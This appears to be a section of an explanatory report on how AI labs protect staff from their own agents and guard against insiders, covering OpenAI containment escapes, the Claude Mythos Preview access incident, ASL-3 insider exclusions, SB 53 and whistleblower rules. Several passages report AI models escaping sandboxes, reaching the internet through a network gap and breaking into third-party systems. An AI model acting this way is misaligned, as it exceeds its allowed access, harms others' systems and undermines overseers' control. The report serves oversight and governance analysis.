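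The controls grew stricter partly because OpenAI's models repeatedly escaped containment. In July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most active was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and began rebuilding its research environments.

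In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The next escape came on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the run took two and a half hours.

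Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. That wording is broad enough to cover employees, who presumably lost access to their most capable agents.

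OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It seems to have widened in steps, because OpenAI says it decided to halt everything else after stopping the first run. Before resuming, the company blocked the gap in two independent layers.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That alone would not have shortened the two and a half hours in September by much, since most of that time passed after a person had started to investigate. The more useful change is that work now pauses automatically when monitors detect a model on the internet.

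The September agent's escape matters to staff because the same company decides when a model is safe enough to leave isolation, and it had just made a basic error in its reasoning. The escape isn't evidence that staff were harmed, since no employee was using the agent as an assistant.

That decision now requires a formal review, which both the model and its safeguards must pass before the model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some tests replay records of employees' earlier work with Codex, which should catch problems that an artificial exercise would miss. These replays may still miss behavior that first appears in a new model, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

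The reviewers work for the company that wants to use the model. An internal safety group can examine decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they didn't yet meet its safety standards. But OpenAI's public account gives no score that a model must reach before employees can use it, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is.

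OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes and publishing the assessors' findings. If the assessors can report on how models behave with staff, their reports would be the first regular outside evidence on internal use.

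### Are staff less protected than customers?

OpenAI staff have more safeguards than an outside developer who works alone. They must use a sandbox, someone monitors for problems, and the company can shut a model down. If "least protected" means having the fewest safeguards, these employees are not the least protected users.

The number of safeguards can overstate how well staff are protected, though, because each one has to hold against a stronger model. A sandbox that stops a released coding agent may not stop an unreleased model that is better at finding security flaws. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests in which the company's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI set up those tests to find such holes before a real escape, and doesn't claim to have found them all. An employee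 using an early model with strict settings could still be in more danger than a customer using an older model with ordinary settings.

Agents used by laboratory staff also have access to more. A freelancer's agent might delete a client's database, but a laboratory's agent could end training runs on hundreds of GPUs or read the source code of a product that more than a billion people could eventually use.

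When an agent damages a laboratory's systems, the engineer running it loses time and perhaps some reputation, but the company pays for the repair and has specialists to do it. PocketOS's founder, by contrast, had to spend a Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. In that sense an employee is better protected than almost any other power user, even when her agent does more damage. Her colleagues, however, can lose work without having chosen to run the agent, and Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's internal tests.

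Employees may also have less choice about the risk than customers do. A cautious company can wait a month before adopting a new model, but an engineer can't easily wait when her team has moved its plans up by six months because of the model.

This account relies heavily on one company's description of itself. OpenAI published most of that description only after its models had broken into someone else's systems. A laboratory with looser settings and no embarrassing incident would have had less reason to publish anything.

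### What the law covers

New laws cover the use of models inside laboratories, but they protect the public from catastrophe and leave it to employers to protect the staff who use the models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to protecting these staff. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A laboratory therefore can't avoid the act simply by not releasing a dangerous model.

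The act's threshold is very high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the deletions that auto mode blocked at Anthropic had wiped out a week's work on 500 GPUs, at $3 per GPU-hour, the loss would have been about $250,000, or one four-thousandth of the property threshold. The harm to an employee whose agent leaked her access token would be even further below the threshold.

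New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state reworked it to follow California's law closely, so its protection for staff is limited in much the same ways. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a deleted branch or an access token in the wrong place would not normally count as such an incident.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release. These are again risks to society at large, such as help with chemical weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The code doesn't give an engineer the right to a sandbox, or the right to refuse to use a model that her employer hasn't finished testing.

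OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company puts these duties into practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework covers both the EU code and California's act, and uses the same thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, partly because its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. Unlike the legal definitions, the older framework doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. A test based on computing power could miss a small but very capable model.

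OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If legislators adopted that idea, staff would benefit indirectly, because problems might come to light before a model reached them, but it would still not govern what an agent may do on an employee's machine.

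Courts may move faster than legislators. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The suit, reported by EconoTimes, seeks a court order requiring safeguards. The case concerns tests rather than everyday staff use, but a win for the state would show that a regulator can require safeguards inside a laboratory before a product is released.

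These rules mention employees only in other roles, as whistleblowers or potential security threats. California protects employees who report serious dangers. Its act also requires large developers to explain how they stop both insiders and outsiders from taking or altering unreleased models, and the EU code lists insiders among the threats that signatories must guard against.

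## Insider risk and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Laboratory staff, outside contractors who test models, and some customers can use a model before the public can. In April 2026, a small online group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability.

### The April 2026 case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as well as about 40 lesser-known organisations. The programme was meant to give members a head start on attackers by letting them find and fix security flaws in their own systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s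 AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had accessed the model on launch day and used it regularly since. Bloomberg's evidence came from an unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group got in partly by using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

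The group's stated interest, according to Bloomberg as quoted by Gizmodo, was in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided hacking tasks so as not to be noticed. They may have had both motives. If Anthropic was watching mainly for dangerous requests, it would have had little reason to notice someone building a website.

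Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company added on 22 April that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. It said this one day after Bloomberg's story, so the finding is preliminary.

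Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a result since. In late April, VKTR noted that the company hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic has probably closed the access, since a news organisation watched a demonstration of it, but it hasn't publicly confirmed this. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which no public evidence confirms or refutes.

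Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anthropic can cut off people who use a model through its systems, but not someone who has copied the weights and runs them on other computers.

### Misuse, carelessness and borrowed access

Insider risk covers three rather different problems, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

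| Problem | What the trusted person does | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate misuse** | Uses real access for something they know is forbidden | A second person's approval; records that the person can't alter |
| **Careless use** | Makes a mistake or takes a shortcut, meaning no harm | Narrow permissions; settings that staff can't loosen |
| **Access used by someone else** | Lends a login, or loses it to a thief, perhaps without knowing | Physical security keys; logins that expire quickly; alerts about unusual use |

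Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that the public first learned of Mythos because a security lapse had left details about it in a publicly accessible database, which looks like carelessness. The compromise of the GitHub employee's device is a clear case of someone else using an employee's access, since the employee had only installed an extension.

The contractor's case seems to combine deliberate misuse with borrowed access. The contractor belonged to the forum, which suggests they knew what the others were doing. If they lent out their credentials, they misused their own access and let others use it. If another member took the credentials without asking, the contractor was a victim of theft, or at worst careless. The public accounts suggest that the contractor lent the credentials but don't prove it.

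A physical security key makes it much harder for a stranger to use a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a willing contractor from logging in and letting friends use the account. To prevent that, Anthropic would need to limit what the contractor's account could reach, or have someone check why the account was using Mythos on launch day.

Anthropic had itself recommended a stricter design in 2023, when it urged AI companies to build systems in which nobody has permanent access to critical environments. Employees would ask a coworker for access, give a business reason, and lose the access after a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model. If the vendor's environment had worked this way for Mythos, one person's credentials presumably wouldn't have been enough to gain access, although the protection would be weaker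 if coworkers approved requests without reading them.

### Programmes that vet the user

A request to find a flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's maintainers or an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also hinders the maintainers. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic therefore checks who is asking and gives approved organisations a more capable model.

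Anthropic was using a milder form of this idea a year earlier for biological research. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exempting vetted customers from some filters after checking that their organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic keeps monitoring those customers and can turn the filters back on.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 and is open to individuals as well as organisations. A security researcher can verify her identity, a company can request access for a whole team, and people who need a more permissive model go through further vetting. This is fairer to independent developers, who were unlikely to be invited to Glasswing. But an identity check does not show what someone intends, so it probably deters misuse mainly by making it easier to trace.

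Both programmes therefore deliberately give some power users fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) explained that Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the preview, runs without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect Anthropic's generally available models. An approved engineer using Mythos 5 gets less protection from the model than a member of the public using Claude Fable 5. The vetting and the partner's own security have to provide the missing protection.

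The April case, as reported, could have happened even if Anthropic had chosen every partner perfectly, although it is often described as a failure of that vetting. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. But the reported route went through a contractor who evaluated models for Anthropic, not through a Glasswing partner. The restrictions on a release have to cover the people who build and test the model as well as the customers who receive it.

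Lindner's worry about the number of people with access is still sound. To use invented figures, suppose 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of lending or losing a login. The chance of at least one such event in a year is about 39%. With 20,000 people it is about 86%, even though each person is as trustworthy as before. Anthropic was also expanding the programme about fourfold. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company added 150 organisations in June, for a total of about 200. They came from 15 countries and included companies in power, healthcare and communications.

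Expanding access also helps more defenders. A hospital network or the maintainers of a widely used code library can't fix flaws they don't know about, and keeping the model with a few dozen giant companies would leave everyone else waiting. Anthropic's June additions included nonprofits that produce code many others rely on. However, expansion also creates more logins that could be compromised.

Lindner went further and argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because this group had a member with real credentials, and its success isn't evidence that any government found a similar person. The case does show that recruiting one contractor might be enough, and a government could offer far more than a chance to play with a new model.

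The publicity may have made matters worse. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's message about Mythos was "effectively a challenge", because it gave people a reason to prove they could get in. But Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet, because it had to explain to dozens of companies why they were getting a model that nobody else could buy.

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, including sealed test environments, explicit limits in each prompt and live monitoring of the model. Anthropic wrote these practices after its models had broken into real systems during tests, and they mostly guard against a misbehaving model. They would do less to stop a tester who shares a login to build websites. Anthropic was also preparing separate practices for partners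 with access to Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic promised about insiders

The best-known security promise about insiders comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for managing catastrophic risk. An earlier version defined AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

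The security half of ASL-3 covers theft of model weights. Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them, and its list of attackers included its own employees. In a footnote, Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to systems that process model weights. But it excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard, defined as anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

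The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill. A brilliant hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider, while a new engineer who can request an hour on the right server counts as a sophisticated one.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Critics objected to the timing and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the new exclusion covered. Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision, but that is hard to defend, since the company no longer promised to protect the weights from the people with the easiest access to them.

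Anthropic's two-party control still applies to exactly the people whom the footnote excludes from the promise. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment, and the permission expires automatically. By excluding these people, Anthropic was in effect declining to guarantee that the control would stop a determined employee, which may simply have been honest.

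The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes theft slow enough to notice. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days. The same limit wouldn't have hindered the Mythos group, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights.

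By August 2026, Anthropic had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It started this work in early April, before Bloomberg's report, so the Mythos case didn't prompt it. For this work, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

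People also disagree about who counts as an insider. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies but kept its weights in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the thieves would have physical access to the machines. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

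Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments without exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the May revision put this threat out of scope, because people with authorised access at a cloud provider count as insiders too. He also doubted that executives would attempt such a theft. Habryka estimated that this reading could expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

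Habryka has the better argument on the wording, since the footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees" and refers to access to systems, not authorised access to weights. But Karnofsky may well be right about the danger. Habryka himself saw only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year, and he didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

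The dispute bears on the April case because the contractor worked for a vendor. If readers can't tell from the policy whether such a person is an insider, they can't learn much from it about how well the company guards against insiders. ASL-3 required partners that host models to have their own protections against insider threats, but it was written to prevent the theft of model weights, so it would largely not cover a group that only used the model.

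Anthropic replaced this arrangement in early 2026 with version 3 of the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now sets security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses the dangers and existing protections in regular Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", although it accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

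Anthropic maintains that ASL-3 proved feasible and led it to develop stronger safeguards. In the argument with Habryka over one footnote, Karnofsky had already come to doubt that the policy should include so much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter. That is a reasonable lesson, but the footnote let outsiders catch Anthropic changing its promise. They can hold the company to less when it sets a goal it may miss without breaking a commitment.

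An older proposal, made by the research organisation RAND in 2024, was more demanding on paper. It set out five security levels for model weights, and a main goal of the third was to reduce insider threats. RAND's scale is separate from Anthropic's, although both have a level 3.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Controls on insiders can also affect people who are trying to make a company safer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company's investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

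The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

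Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have good reasons to talk to an evaluator and still send something the rules forbid. A laboratory has real secrets, and a leaked document can help a thief even if the safety researcher who sent it meant well. But an outside evaluation is of little use if the evaluator learns only what the company wants it to know.

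The three dismissals damage trust whichever side is right. If another researcher finds a worrying test result and isn't sure whether METR may see it, she is now more likely to ask a lawyer first or leave it out. Nobody will be able to count the warnings withheld this way, although the company can roughly count the leaks it prevents.

Clearer channels would help. Five weeks later, OpenAI included METR in its embedded assessments. If the rules for those assessments spell out what employees may tell the assessors, a researcher won't have to guess whether sharing something with them is part of her job or a breach.

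California's SB 53 protects only some disclosures of this kind. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it forbids developers from punishing them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need only reasonable grounds for believing what they report.

The act also limits who may receive the report. An employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among them, so this part of the act might not have protected the three researchers even if they were warning METR about something serious. There is also no public evidence that their messages met its very high threshold for danger.

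The act's protections are fairly strong where they apply. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The act's whistleblower protections cover employees but not contractors. Someone at an outside firm who evaluates an unreleased model, as the contractor in the Mythos case did, may be among the first to notice that it is dangerous. That person can have enough access to count as a security risk, but the act would not protect them if they reported the danger.
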